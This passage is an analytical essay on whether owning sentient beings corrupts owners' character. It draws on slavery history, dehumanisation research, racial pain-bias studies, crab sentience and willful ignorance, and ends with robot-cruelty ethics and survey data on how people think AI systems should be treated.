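The philosopher Kate Manne rejects the assumption that seeing someone as human protects them. The Hedgehog Review's *Who Do We Think We Are?* (2021) quotes her complaint, in a 2016 article, that theorists overstate how far recognising people as human makes us "treat others decently". Her argument, in outline, is this:

1. Only a human being can be a rival, a traitor, a criminal or an upstart.
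2. People often hurt others because they see them in one of these ways and want to punish them or put them in their place.
3. Punishment and humiliation do this only if the victim understands them.
4. So a good deal of cruelty depends on recognising the victim as human, and recognition alone will not prevent it.

Manne's argument fits some of the worst behaviour that former slaves described. Mrs. Flint tormented Harriet Jacobs out of jealousy, which implies that she saw Jacobs as a human rival. The argument explains neglect less well, because a planter who hands out too few blankets in January isn't punishing anyone or putting anyone in their place.

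The psychologist Harriet Over raised wider doubts in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2021). The hypothesis is that people see their victims as similar to animals or objects, and that this removes inhibitions against harming them.

Over disputes the first part by pointing out that animal comparisons are often compliments, as in Richard the Lionheart. American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on a flag to represent themselves. Nazi propagandists called Jews parasites, but in the same pamphlets they also called them swindlers and slanderers, which parasites cannot be. Over adds that psychologists have measured humanness with mostly pleasant traits, such as civility and warmth, because they asked people how humans differ from other animals. If they had asked how humans differ from angels, people might have mentioned spite and greed, and a hated group could then rate as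 more human than one's own.

She disputes the second part, observing that people can see a being as less than human and still look after it devotedly. Parents care for a baby without crediting it with refinement or maturity, and families treasure their pets. Ranking a dog below a person therefore doesn't by itself put the dog in danger.

Over thinks propagandists compare people to vermin because it is an efficient way to call them disgusting, dangerous and low at once. Comparing people to oxen would suggest they ought to be enslaved. An owner could use such a comparison to justify himself without believing it literally.

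Psychologists who study dehumanisation didn't accept most of Over's argument. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, called her target a straw man and said she had ignored much of the evidence. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, found her suggestions useful but said she was mainly attacking an exaggerated version of what researchers claim. They have a point, since few psychologists say that people literally mistake their victims for rats.

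But her criticism of the measures has held up better. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (2026) defends the concept but accepts that measuring it with lists of human traits becomes a problem when there is another reason to deny a person those traits. Adults, for instance, credit children with less advanced reasoning without thinking them less human. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (2024) also supports her on punishment.

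### Human and subhuman at once

Smith eventually gave up his first account. He says in *Human Monsters* that it took him about five years of research to find a satisfactory replacement, which he first sketched in 2016. He now accepts that people who dehumanise others also recognise them as human, and he thinks that this supports his theory. Smith (2025), in *Real Dehumanization*, argues as follows:

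1. People automatically see other human beings as human.
2. People also defer to those they take for experts, even against their own senses, as when a physicist tells them that a solid chair is mostly empty space.
3. When such experts say that some group is subhuman, many people believe it but can't stop seeing human beings.
4. So they think of the same person as wholly human and wholly subhuman at the same time.

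Logically, nobody can be both human and subhuman. Smith replies that minds are full of contradictions, and that Manne is wrong to interpret people's beliefs as consistent. In *Human, Subhuman, or Both?*, written for the Philosophy Talk website, he cites a woman who took part in an attack on Roma in the Romanian town of Hadereni in 1993. She told a reporter that it would have been better to burn more of the people, and then that Gypsies were not really people.

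Smith applies this to slavery by responding to the historian Winthrop Jordan, who wrote in 1968 that daily life on a plantation proved "undeniably" that slaves were human. Jordan concluded that American colonists did not really think Africans were beasts. Smith answers that the colonists could have thought so despite this evidence. He also believes that Davis made slaveholders seem too rational by describing them as alternating between the two views, when they held both at once. But Smith and Davis disagree less than this suggests, because Smith's 2025 article also describes dehumanisers as alternating between the two in their thoughts.

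People do hold contradictory beliefs, but Smith's theory is hard to test because it fits both a master who chats with his cook about her children and one who calls her a beast. Smith does make one testable prediction. He thinks that dehumanised people disturb those who dehumanise them because they seem to belong to two kinds at once, much as a werewolf is more disturbing than a wolf. This fits the lynch mobs of the 1890s fairly well, but it is much harder to believe of planter families who ate what enslaved cooks had prepared and handed their babies to enslaved nurses.

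Smith uses "less than human" to mean having less intrinsic value than a human being. Someone could believe a woman is less than human in this sense and still be right about everything she thinks and feels.

### Evidence from slave law

Slave laws are useful evidence of whether slaveholders recognized slaves' humanity, because slaveholders wrote many of them, for practical purposes and mostly for each other to read. In 1788 James Madison, who owned slaves, wrote in *The Federalist* that because the law punished a slave for violence against others, it regarded him as "a moral person, not as a mere article of property". Madison described the law correctly, though the point also helped him present the southern case for counting slaves when allotting seats in Congress.

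Frederick Douglass argued in an 1852 speech that slaveholders acknowledged the humanity of slaves in the laws they made to govern them. He said that Virginia could execute a Black man for seventy-two crimes but a white man for only two of them, which amounted to admitting that a slave was a responsible being. He also pointed to laws against teaching slaves to read, and said he would debate whether slaves were men only when someone could show him similar laws about the beasts of the field.

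North Carolina passed one of these laws in 1830. According to its preamble, teaching slaves to read and write tends to "excite dissatisfaction in their minds" and to produce rebellion. Hugh Auld told his wife much the same thing. A slave who taught another to read would receive thirty-nine lashes. The legislators evidently assumed that slaves could follow an argument, resent their position, plan a revolt and feel the pain of a whipping. They made an exception for arithmetic, presumably because a slave who could count was useful to his owner.

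The criminal laws are weaker evidence that slaveholders recognized the humanity of enslaved people than the reading bans are. Courts in medieval France tried pigs for killing children and hanged them, so a trial doesn't prove that anyone thinks the defendant has a conscience. But a ban on teaching enslaved people to read made sense only if lawmakers believed they could learn.

Virginia also compensated owners for slaves it executed, so it could hang a man as a responsible criminal while paying his master for lost property. Davis notes that states made murdering a slave a capital crime, although slaves were chattels. Smith might see these laws as examples of the double vision he describes.

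A simpler explanation is that lawmakers had no doubt that slaves were human and wrote whatever rule protected slaveholders. Southern courts generally let enslaved people testify against each other but not against white people. White people's interests easily explain that difference, but no theory about how well slaves could see and remember would.

### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

Manne and Davis may each be right about different kinds of violence. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, tested this in five experiments on Americans recruited online. They distinguished harming someone to get something else, such as money, from harming him because he seems to deserve it. They measured dehumanisation by asking participants how capable the victim was of planning, feeling pain, loving and hating. A low score meant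 that a participant saw less mind in the victim.

| Participants | Harm for gain | Harm that seems deserved |
|---|---|---|
| 187 | The less mind people saw in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals, the more they approved of using them (r = −.39) | No link between mind seen in murderers and enemy soldiers and approval of killing them (r = −.01) |
| 101 | The less mind people saw in Iraqi civilians, the more they approved of drone strikes that killed them (r = −.34) | No clear link for strikes that killed ISIS terrorists (r = .11) |
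| 363 | Willingness to break a stranger's thumb for $2 million, from 1 to 7: 4.64 if he was just "a man", 3.90 if he had a name and a personality | The same, because he recruited poor young women into prostitution: 4.04 and 4.13 |
| 352 | Mind seen in a stranger, from 1 to 5: 3.91 after imagining pricking him with a pin for $10, 4.46 without imagining it | The same, for an evil stranger whom the pin would punish: 3.98 and 3.78 |
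| 362 | The same as the row above, with the stranger asleep: 2.99 and 2.85 | 3.60 and 2.98 |

In the first two experiments, Rai and colleagues measured only attitudes, so people might have approved of sweatshops first and thought less of the workers afterwards. The thumb experiment addressed this by varying how the stranger was described. One version called him John and said he had brown hair and was ambitious but insecure, while the other called him only a man. People were more willing to hurt the anonymous man for money, but no more willing to hurt him as a punishment.

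This evidence is weaker than it looks. The argument depends on the description having a different effect for each motive, but that difference was not clear (p = .086). Leaving out a man's name and personality is also a mild way to dehumanise him, and people may just find it harder to hurt somebody they know something about.

The pin experiments produced clearer differences between the motives, of which financial gain is the most relevant to owners. People who imagined hurting an ordinary stranger for ten dollars afterwards attributed less mind to him, which looks like motivated denial of mind. Those who imagined punishing a sleeping villain attributed more mind to him. Rai and colleagues suggest that someone who wants to punish needs a victim who can understand why he is suffering.

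Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, used much larger samples to repeat 26 online experiments from one journal. Fourteen of the replications succeeded, with effects that were on average about 70% as large as the original ones. FORRT, which keeps a public record of replications, lists the study by Rai and colleagues among the successes. But Holzmeister and colleagues retested only one result from each article, and chose results that were originally significant at the 5% level. They can't have confirmed the difference between motives in the thumb experiment, because it was not significant at that level.

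Some psychologists objected that Rai and colleagues had defined dehumanisation too narrowly, because broader forms of it might still be related to punishment. In *Reply to Fincher et al*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) described the narrow definition as a strength. That is reasonable for an experiment, but an overseer who called a man a brute while whipping him for insolence may well have been dehumanising him in the way Davis describes, even if he thought the man understood the punishment.

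The participants also only imagined harming people. *Dehumanization and mass violence* (2022), a study of Nazi propaganda, notes that evidence connecting dehumanisation with real atrocities is scarce.

If the findings apply to slaveholders, we would expect them to see less mind in slaves when they cut rations or sold children for money, and to see minds clearly when they punished someone for answering back. But owners could not always ignore slaves' minds when harming them for gain, as the invented example of Calder threatening to sell a woman's son illustrates. Seeing less mind would have been easiest for an absentee planter in London, who knew his slaves only as names and prices in a ledger.

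### Knowing that it hurts

The writers in this dispute mostly disagree about whether slaveholders saw slaves as *human*, while the perception claim is about whether owners recognise *sentience*. The two sides hardly differ on sentience, since someone who likens people to animals can still be sure that those people feel pain. So even if Davis and Smith are entirely right, they give little support to the perception claim.

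Some slaveholders and their allies said that Black people felt less. Jefferson wrote in *Notes on the State of Virginia* that their griefs were "transient". In 1851 the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright claimed to have discovered a disease that made slaves' skin partly insensitive. These statements are the best historical evidence that slaveholders failed to see the humanity of enslaved people, because both men had spent years around them and could have known better.

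Neither Jefferson nor Cartwright acted as if he believed his own claims about slaves' feelings. In 1803 a boy in Jefferson's nail factory badly injured another with a hammer. As a warning to the other boys, Jefferson wanted the attacker sold so far away that to them it would be as if he had died. The warning would have been useless if their griefs had been as brief as Jefferson said. Cartwright recommended whipping slaves who seemed likely to run away. The two men's claims are therefore poor evidence of what they were able to recognise.

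Suppose four planters each sell a woman's child. Adams has never noticed that she is attached to the child. Baker knows that she will grieve but doesn't count her grief as a reason to do anything. Clay does count it as a reason, and is sorry, but wants the money more. Dunn sells the child because she will grieve, to punish her for insolence. Only Adams has failed to perceive something, and only he might change his mind if a neighbour told him how she felt, because the others already know.

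Many slaveholders seem to have been like Baker. He may once have lost sleep whenever he sold a child, then found that it got easier. His character would have become seriously worse, which would support the local claim, even though he could still recognise grief as well as anyone else.

Baker sees that the woman is grieving, but he can't see that her grief is a reason to keep her child with her. Someone who agrees with Korsgaard that feelings can help us perceive reasons might fairly call him blind. But the perception claim, as defined here, concerns only whether he sees that she is grieving.

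Rai and colleagues suggest that when Nazis compared Jews to rats, they may mainly have reduced the German public's sympathy for Jews rather than fuelled the hatred of Nazi officials. Something similar could be true of slavery. A mill owner in Manchester who bought cotton from Baker never had to manage the woman or listen to her cry, and could easily persuade himself that she felt little. Some of the people worst at recognising slaves' suffering may therefore never have owned a slave.

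## What population data show about slaveholders and their descendants

The nearest thing to an experiment on slaveholders is the lottery in which the state of Georgia gave away land in 1832.

### The Georgia land lottery

Georgia had taken the land from the Cherokee Nation and divided much of it into plots of about 160 acres. Officials put the entrants' names in one large drum and the plots in another, and drew from both at once. White men could enter if they were at least eighteen and had lived in Georgia for three years, and men with a wife and children got two draws. A winner could claim his plot for an $18 fee or sell his right to it.

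Hall, Huff and Kuriwaki (2019), in *Wealth, Slaveownership, and Fighting for the Confederacy*, used the lottery to study why white southerners fought in the Civil War. They had a list of winners but no list of losers, so they searched the 1850 census for men who were old enough to have entered and had a child born in Georgia between 1829 and 1832. These men were almost certainly entitled to two draws, and more than 97% of eligible men are thought to have entered. They counted a man as a winner if his name closely matched one on the list, and a loser otherwise. The sample had 13,414 households, about 15% of them winners.

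By 1850, the winners' households owned on average 0.94 more slaves than the losers' households and were 6.4 percentage points more likely to own any. Their land and buildings were worth only about $150 more. During the war, the winners' households sent on average 0.3 more men to the Confederate army. Winners also had more sons, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the share of their men who fought was also about six percentage points higher.

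This design largely removes the selection effect, since a callous man was no more likely to win the lottery than a kind one. But the lottery randomly assigned wealth, not slaves. Winners chose to buy slaves, and any effect on their families could have come from being richer.

Hall and colleagues also compared households across the whole Confederacy. Those that owned slaves sent about 0.12 more soldiers than those that didn't, plus 0.017 for each additional slave. By a rough calculation from these rates, the winners' extra slaves would account for only about 0.02 of their 0.3 extra soldiers. Mistaken matches between men with the same name could explain some of the gap, but it is big enough to suggest that winning changed more about these families than the number of slaves they owned.

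Enlisting is also a poor measure of character. Hall and colleagues think slaveholding families fought more because a Confederate defeat would wipe out much of their wealth, and a man who fights to protect his money is not necessarily crueller than his neighbour. He may also fight because he is brave or would be ashamed to stay at home. In counties where more men from slaveholding households fought, more men from other households did too (a correlation of 0.82), which suggests that local pressure mattered.

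Slaveholders might also have found it easier to leave home because slaves could work the farm while they were away. To check this, Hall and colleagues looked only at men who joined in 1861, when many people expected a short war and therefore a short absence. Winning the lottery had at least as large an effect that year. The researchers also mention that living with slavery may have made people more committed to it. That would be closer to a change in character, but the results can't distinguish it from a wish to protect an investment.

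Most of these soldiers were the winners' sons. If slaveholding shaped them, it may have done so while they were growing up, as Jefferson feared, rather than through anything they owned themselves.

Historians could learn more about character from the same families. Court records might show whether winners and their sons were more often accused of assaulting white neighbours. The minutes of Baptist churches, which disciplined members for fighting and drunkenness, might also help. If winners behaved worse, that would be good evidence that something about their new wealth affected how they treated people they didn't own. Comparing them with people who won a similar amount somewhere they couldn't buy slaves would be better still.

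### Counties where slavery was common

*The Political Legacy of American Slavery* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2016) looks for effects that have lasted into the present. It compares the share of each southern county's population who were slaves in 1860 with the attitudes of more than 40,000 white southerners surveyed from 2006 to 2011. It adjusts for differences between counties in 1860, such as population, farm values and access to railways.

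If slaves had made up 50% of the population in one county and 30% in an otherwise similar one, the share of white people today who call themselves Democrats would be about 2.3 percentage points lower in the first county, and the share who support affirmative action would be about 3 points lower. White people there would also score 0.08 points higher on a five-point scale of racial resentment, based on questions such as whether Black people should overcome prejudice without help, as other minorities did.

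These are small differences, and voting Republican or opposing affirmative action isn't a vice. The most relevant evidence comes from an older set of surveys in which people rated how warmly they felt towards white and Black people from 0 to 100. Where the slave share was 20 percentage points higher, the gap in favour of white people was about seven points wider. But this result comes from only 50 counties.

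Planters didn't choose where to settle at random, so the counties may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. Acharya and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a variable that affected how common slavery was but should have no other effect on attitudes today. Their instrument was how well the local soil and climate suit cotton. When they used only the differences in slavery that cotton suitability could explain, the estimated effects on the main survey measures roughly doubled.

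The method fails if land suitable for cotton affects attitudes other than through slavery, for instance by keeping a county rural. Acharya and colleagues checked this outside the South, where such land had not led to slavery by 1860. White people's attitudes there were either barely related to cotton suitability or related in the opposite direction from the South. This supports the method, though cotton might still have affected southern counties in other ways after slavery ended.

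These data don't show which people are descended from slaveholders. A white woman in a Mississippi cotton county might be descended from a planter, from a poor farmer who never owned anyone, or from somebody who moved there from Ohio in 1985. Acharya and colleagues found no sign that migration explained their results, but they measured the history of places rather than families.

Acharya and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how white people responded to emancipation, rather than to slaveholding itself. Planters now had to pay wages to people who could leave, and in many counties Black voters outnumbered white ones. White people there had strong economic and political reasons to keep Black people down, so they encouraged violence and racist laws. Acharya and colleagues think this made existing racism worse where slavery had been common, and that parents passed it on to their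 children.

They offer several kinds of evidence for this. Counties had nearly two more lynchings of Black people per 100,000 residents between 1882 and 1930 for each extra 10 percentage points of their population that had been enslaved. The link between slavery and modern attitudes was weaker in counties where farmers quickly bought tractors in the 1930s and so needed less cheap labour. In a survey that followed 241 southern high school students from 1965 to 1997, those whose parents felt warmer towards white people than towards Black people tended to feel the same way, even in middle age.

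If this explanation is right, the county figures are weak evidence of how ownership affects an owner. Much of the hostility grew after slaveholders had lost their slaves, and poor white people who had never owned any shared it. The pattern could have arisen even if owning people had not changed any planter's character. It looks more like what psychologists found with meat-eaters, who think less of a being when they have a reason to use it, whether or not they own it.

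### Whether the difference was older

If the postwar explanation is right, white people in counties with many slaves were no more racist before the war than white people elsewhere in the South. Acharya and colleagues tested this with 1851 elections in Georgia and Mississippi, in which moderates ran against politicians who talked openly of leaving the Union. They found little connection between how many slaves a county had and how it voted.

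Bateman and Schickler argue in *Deeper Roots* (*Journal of Historical Political Economy*, 2023) that this was the wrong test. In their summary of the article, also called *Deeper Roots*, they explain that people mostly voted for their usual party under a new name. Voters who did abandon their party for the moderates tended to live in places with few slaves.

Bateman and Schickler think votes in state legislatures are better evidence. They studied North Carolina, Tennessee and Virginia, where politicians debated the rights of free Black people before the Civil War. Legislators from areas with many slaves were generally more likely to vote to restrict those rights, for example by limiting who could learn to read or write. So support for white supremacy was already linked to slavery decades before emancipation.

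This reopens the possibility that slaveholding shaped slaveholders' attitudes. Other explanations are possible too. People with harsher views may have been more likely to become slaveholders or to settle where slavery was common. Planters also had a practical reason to restrict free Black people, who might help slaves escape or revolt. Bateman and Schickler accept that slavery, understood broadly, affected white attitudes across the South, but they argue that nobody can isolate the moment when it did so, because slavery lasted for centuries and could have affected people in many ways.

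Three months later, in *Slavery, Politics, and Causality*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2023) repeated that prewar racial attitudes could not easily explain their results. Even if they are wrong about that, the legislators' votes don't show that owning slaves made anyone more racist.

### Implicit bias

*Historical roots of implicit bias in slavery* (Payne, Vuletich and Brown-Iannuzzi, 2019) used the same 1860 figures but measured attitudes with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort faces and words as fast as they can. Someone scores above zero if they are quicker when white faces share a key with pleasant words, and Black faces with unpleasant ones, than with the reverse pairing. More than 2.5 million Black and white Americans took the test online between 2002 and 2016.

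White people's average bias in favour of white people was higher where slaves had made up a larger share of the population, with a correlation of 0.37 across counties and 0.64 across states. Black people showed the opposite pattern, with less bias in favour of white people where slavery had been more common. The history of slavery was not linked in this way to bias against overweight people, so these places weren't just more prejudiced in general.

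Despite the correlation, the differences between counties are tiny. In the paper's model, going from a county with no slaves to one where everyone was a slave would raise the average score by about 0.04, the difference between the average scores in San Francisco and Lexington, Kentucky. Test-takers were also younger and better educated than Americans in general, with a median age of 23.

The test is particularly unsuited to measuring anything as lasting as moral character, because when people retake it within a month, their two scores correlate at only about 0.41. Payne and colleagues think individual scores are unstable because implicit bias reflects places more than individuals. They argue that people who live where most poor people are Black see that inequality every day, which prompts automatic associations. They found that Black poverty and low social mobility explained part of the link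 between slavery and white people's scores, though they warn that correlations like these can't show causation.

If people absorb this bias from the place where they live, a newcomer with no southern ancestors would pick it up too, and a planter's great-granddaughter might lose hers by moving to Seattle. The bias would then be an effect of slavery, but not a trait that slaveholders acquired by owning people and passed down to their descendants.

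*The Great Migration and implicit bias in the northern United States* (Vuletich, Sommet and Payne, 2023) extended the research to places where few residents' families would have owned slaves. Between 1910 and 1970, millions of Black southerners moved to the North and West. White residents' implicit bias in a county today is related to the size of its Black population in about 1930. So a place can have a lasting pattern of racial bias even if it had few slaveholders.

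More recent evidence also suggests that slavery had a lasting effect on living conditions. *Historical slavery predicts modern mortality gaps between Black and White Americans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that found a wider gap between Black and white death rates in counties that had more slaves in 1860. Differences in income and education seem to maintain the gap, and they could do so for generations whatever the character of the people who live there.

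### The belief that Black people feel less pain

Beliefs about pain bear more directly on whether owners recognise sentience than attitudes to affirmative action do, and doctors in slave societies wrote about them. Benjamin Moseley, an English surgeon who had worked in Jamaica, claimed in the 1780s that Black people could almost disregard pain that a white man would find unbearable. He said he had amputated the legs of many who held the upper part of the limb themselves. Samuel Cartwright, who described a disease of insensitive skin among Black people, wrote in the same tradition.

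Moseley's evidence shows only that his patients kept still. He doesn't seem to have considered that a man may not scream if he has learned that nobody will help him. But he would hardly have been proud of their composure unless he thought that losing a leg was painful.

Historians often mention J. Marion Sims, an Alabama surgeon who repeatedly operated on enslaved women without anaesthetic in the 1840s. In his memoirs he wrote that one of them, Lucy, was in extreme agony, and he praised her courage. Whatever Sims believed about Black people in general, he could see that Lucy was suffering and continued anyway.

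Similar beliefs still exist. In 2016, Kelly Hoffman and colleagues showed 222 white medical students and residents (doctors still in training) a list of statements about biological differences between Black and white people, most of them false. *Misunderstanding of race as biology has deep negative biological and social consequences* (Lujan and DiCarlo, 2024) reports that 40% of first- and second-year students and about 25% of residents believed that Black people have thicker skin than white people, though Hoffman and colleagues included anyone who thought the statement was possibly true.

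The participants also read about a Black patient and a white patient with painful conditions. Those who accepted more of the false statements rated the Black patient's pain lower than the white patient's, and their recommendations for treating it were less accurate. Those who accepted fewer rated the Black patient's pain higher, and their recommendations were equally accurate for both patients. These results link the beliefs to judgements of pain but don't show that one caused the other. Lujan and DiCarlo repeated the figures eight years later but didn't test a new group of students.

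In *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain*, Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012) asked people to imagine eighteen mishaps, such as getting shampoo in the eye or slamming a hand in a car door. Participants rated how much each would hurt them, then how much it would hurt a stranger in a photograph. The 240 white participants thought a Black stranger would feel less pain than a white one (*d* = 0.51). Participants who scored higher on the usual measures of prejudice didn't show a bigger difference.

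Smaller groups, including 35 Black people and 43 nurses and nursing students, gave similar results, but these depended on adjusting for how much pain participants said they would feel themselves. The result for nurses also stopped being significant if the researchers included 13 people who had guessed what the study was about. In another experiment, participants of the same sex all saw the same face, a blend of a Black and a white one, and expected the person to feel less pain when the researchers labelled the face Black.

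Black participants showed the bias too, so it can't simply be an attitude that slaveholders passed down to their descendants. Trawalter and colleagues suspected that people assume a hard life makes someone tough. They tested this in their last two experiments and concluded that the bias comes from how people see status and hardship, not from race as such.

A slaveholder who fed people badly, worked them until dark and whipped them may have assumed that such a hard life made them feel less. His own cruelty would then have seemed to show that they could bear it. But his visitors could have made the same mistake without owning anyone. American doctors in the nineteenth century also thought that labourers were less sensitive to pain than educated ladies, although nobody owned the labourers.

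These experiments recorded only what people expected a stranger to feel. In 2019 Peter Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues used pictures of faces to come closer to testing whether people miss the signs of actual pain. White participants needed a stronger expression on a Black face than on a white one before they saw pain. They may have applied a stricter standard to Black faces, been less able to detect pain on them, or both. Part of the difference seemed to come from the difficulty people have in reading faces of another race.

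Connecting any of these beliefs to slaveholding would require evidence that owning slaves made them more common. Researchers could test whether people underestimate Black people's pain more in counties where slavery was common, using cotton land as an instrument. But even a clear result would leave the problem that Bateman and Schickler raised, since slavery could have spread the belief through doctors, newspapers or poverty as easily as through owners. Hoffman and Trawalter didn't compare participants by whether their ancestors had owned slaves. People can also learn ideas about race without having slaveholding ancestors. Lujan and DiCarlo report that nearly 40% of medical students in one Korean study thought of race as biological, and they presumably learned this from books and teachers.

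The account books of southern doctors might be more useful, because they sometimes list what each patient received. Some of these doctors bought slaves partway through their careers and others never did. If the buyers began giving Black patients less opium for the same injuries after becoming owners, including patients who belonged to other people, and the doctors who never bought anyone made no such change, that would be some evidence that owning people had changed how the buyers judged pain. However, a doctor's view of Black patients' pain might already have been changing when he decided to buy slaves.

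## When it is unknown whether the owned being is sentient

Someone who owns a crab or a chatbot has to decide how to treat it without knowing whether it can feel anything. A doctor who doubted that his Black patients felt much pain could have asked them, but a crab can't answer, and a chatbot's answer is weak evidence. It may well say that it suffers, but it learned to talk from text in which people describe their own feelings. Leading questions can also change its reply, according to *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024).

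If the owned being can't feel, the carry-over claim could still be true, because the habits an owner forms in treating it might still affect how he treats people. The narrow perception claim would be false of him, since an owner who sees no feelings in an unfeeling thing is right. The constitutive claim wouldn't apply, because it concerns owners of sentient beings. The local claim would be half true at best, because the owner might have become more willing to hurt the thing but couldn't hurt it.

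Owners have to act before anyone knows whether the being is sentient, and they can be at fault in the meantime. An owner may recklessly take a serious risk of causing suffering for too little reason. He may also avoid evidence because he fears what he would have to give up if the being were sentient. Both faults require a real chance that the being is sentient. An owner can also practise cruelty, which requires only that the being seem to feel.

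### Two crab farmers

Suppose Jean Reeve and Tom Skerry each farm crabs and kill 10,000 a year by dropping them alive into boiling water. Both think there is a 20% chance that crabs feel pain. A machine that stuns the crabs first would cost 10p a crab, and both farmers say they would pay 40p a crab for stunning if they were certain that crabs feel pain. At 20%, stunning is worth only 8p a crab to them (20% of 40p), so neither buys the machine. They would buy it if they thought the chance was above 25%.

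A biologist offers each of them a free summary of the research on pain in crabs. Reeve reads it, but Skerry throws his away because he suspects he would have to buy the machine if he read it.

We can work out what the summary was worth to him. Suppose both farmers expect it either to raise their estimate to 50% or to lower it to 5%. These must average out to the 20% they start with, so the chance of a rise is one in three. If their estimate rises, stunning becomes worth 20p a crab, which is 10p more than it costs. If it falls, they carry on as before and lose nothing. Reading the summary is therefore worth a third of 10p per crab, or about £333 a year. The statistician I. J. Good proved more generally in 1967 that someone who will act sensibly on free evidence can never expect to do worse by looking at it.

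Skerry's refusal is therefore inconsistent with the values he professes. Perhaps he would never pay 40p to spare a crab, or perhaps he would feel obliged to pay and wants to avoid that obligation. Either way, he has a fault that Reeve lacks, although both have killed crabs in the same way and given the same odds that crabs are sentient. He would have this fault even if crabs feel nothing, because he didn't know that and made sure he wouldn't find out.

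Whether the farmers are reckless is a separate question. If 40p is a shamefully low price to put on being boiled alive, both farmers are reckless, and reading the summary doesn't excuse Reeve for the crabs she has already killed. She might read it, raise her estimate to 50% and still not buy the machine. She would be more reckless than Skerry, even though only he would be avoiding evidence.

Owners who are unsure whether crabs are sentient can read some evidence. In 2013 Barry Magee and Robert Elwood gave shore crabs electric shocks in one of two dark shelters, and most of the crabs soon learned to choose the other shelter. This learning is more than a reflex, though it doesn't prove that the shocks hurt. In 2022 the British Parliament passed a law that recognises crabs as sentient.

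Skerry's fault is that he lets nothing change his estimate. This isn't quite motivated denial of mind, because he hasn't talked himself into a lower one. He and Reeve would give the same answer on a survey, so the usual ratings of animals' minds wouldn't show the difference between them. He may also be perfectly able to recognise pain, but that helps the crabs little if he never uses the ability.

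Many people avoid learning whether their choices harm others, even when they have only $1 to lose. In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang let students choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When students could see that taking the $6 would leave a stranger with $1 instead of $5, 74% chose the $5. Other students had to click a button to learn how their choice affected the stranger. Clicking was free, but 44% didn't do it. The groups were small, but a later review of similar experiments, with more than 6,500 participants, found that about 40% preferred not to know.

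None of these people owned anything that might suffer. Skerry has about £1,000 a year at stake, so he has a stronger motive to avoid the evidence, which will last as long as he keeps crabs. A man he hires to do the boiling wouldn't have to pay for the machine, so he could read the summary without worrying about the cost. This is a reason to think that ownership itself encourages avoidance. But Skerry also has the best reason to read the summary, since only he can buy the machine, and some owners would act on that reason.

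### Kant's argument applied to robots

A toy robot can show many signs of distress that people readily understand, and a crab shows few, but hardly anyone thinks the robot feels distress. Kant argued that people who are cruel to animals become crueler to other people. His argument doesn't depend on whether the victim feels anything, so several writers have extended it to robots.

Kate Darling, who studies how people relate to robots, argued in 2016 that the law might protect lifelike robots for much the same reason that it protects some animals. If abusing such robots makes people more callous towards living things, we have a reason to restrain the abuse even though the robots don't suffer. At a workshop in 2013, she and a colleague gave groups of people robot dinosaurs to play with, then told the groups to destroy the robots. Everyone refused until the organisers threatened to destroy all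 the dinosaurs unless someone took a hatchet to one, which a man eventually did.

The workshop shows how easily people come to feel for a machine, but it doesn't show that hitting one would change them. In a later experiment with a mallet and a small robotic bug, Darling and two colleagues found that people with more empathy hesitated longer to strike the bug if it had come with a name and a story. So if people who smash robots turn out to be callous, this may be another selection effect, because gentler people didn't want to smash them.

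David Levy, who has written about love and sex with robots, argued in 2009 that children who see their parents scream at a robot or hit it might come to think it acceptable for people to treat each other this way. Jefferson had said much the same about children who watched a parent rage at a slave, and an article in The New Atlantis explicitly compares the children of robot owners with those of slaveholders.

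The comparison between a planter's son and a girl who barks orders at a smart speaker is fair in that both might copy the behaviour they see. But the planter's son also saw an enslaved person cringe and learned that fear gets results, while the girl learns only that the speaker plays the song. A humanoid robot that flinched and apologised would be closer to what Jefferson described.

A sceptic can point to video games, in which millions of people kill characters who scream and beg. In a 2019 study of 1,004 British teenagers, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein found no link between how much the teenagers played violent games and how aggressive their parents or carers said they were. If people generally became cruel by practising cruelty on things that merely seem to feel, we would expect some sign of it here.

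The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno has suggested that people could enjoy a robot pet as they enjoy a novel, by imagining its feelings without believing in them. *The Virtuous Servant Owner* (Navon, 2021) replies that we spend a limited time with a novel and have no effect on its characters, while a robot shares our home and responds to us for years. That is a real difference, although players also affect the characters in games. Evidence that people treat robots less like fiction the longer they own them would be a stronger objection to Rodogno's suggestion.

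### Vice without virtue

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, thinks that cruelty to a robot can show real vice but that kindness to one need not show real virtue. This sounds inconsistent at first, because if kicking a robot dog counts against a man, we would expect stroking it to count in his favour.

One explanation is that a bad desire is enough for vice, but kindness requires both warm feelings and noticing who needs them. A man who wants to make something suffer and enjoys its whimpering has a bad desire, even if the whimpering comes from a speaker. If a man comforts a robot all evening while his mother lies ill upstairs, his tenderness is misplaced and she is worse off for it.

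Sparrow argues that cruelty to a robot can show vice, but kindness to one doesn't show virtue. This asymmetry concerns what behaviour shows about a person's character, not how it changes that character. Kindness to a robot might still help someone become virtuous, as Aristotle thought people become brave by acting bravely. The asymmetry should also shrink as sentience becomes more likely. Someone who stuns crabs because they might feel pain shows proper concern even if crabs turn out not to feel it, since nobody could have known.

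Many people seem to share Sparrow's view of cruelty. In a 2020 study by Bartneck and Keijsers, cited by Harris and Anthis, participants didn't rate abusing a robot as significantly more acceptable than abusing a person. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate how acceptable various actions were from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral.

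| Treatment of an AI system | Average acceptability |
|---|---|
| Thanking an AI assistant and treating it with courtesy | 6.01 |
| An organisation shutting down a system that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing | 5.24 |
| Deleting an AI companion that says it has feelings and asks its owner not to "kill" it | 4.75 |
| A workplace treating a system with humanlike intelligence as property to buy, sell or discard at will | 3.65 |
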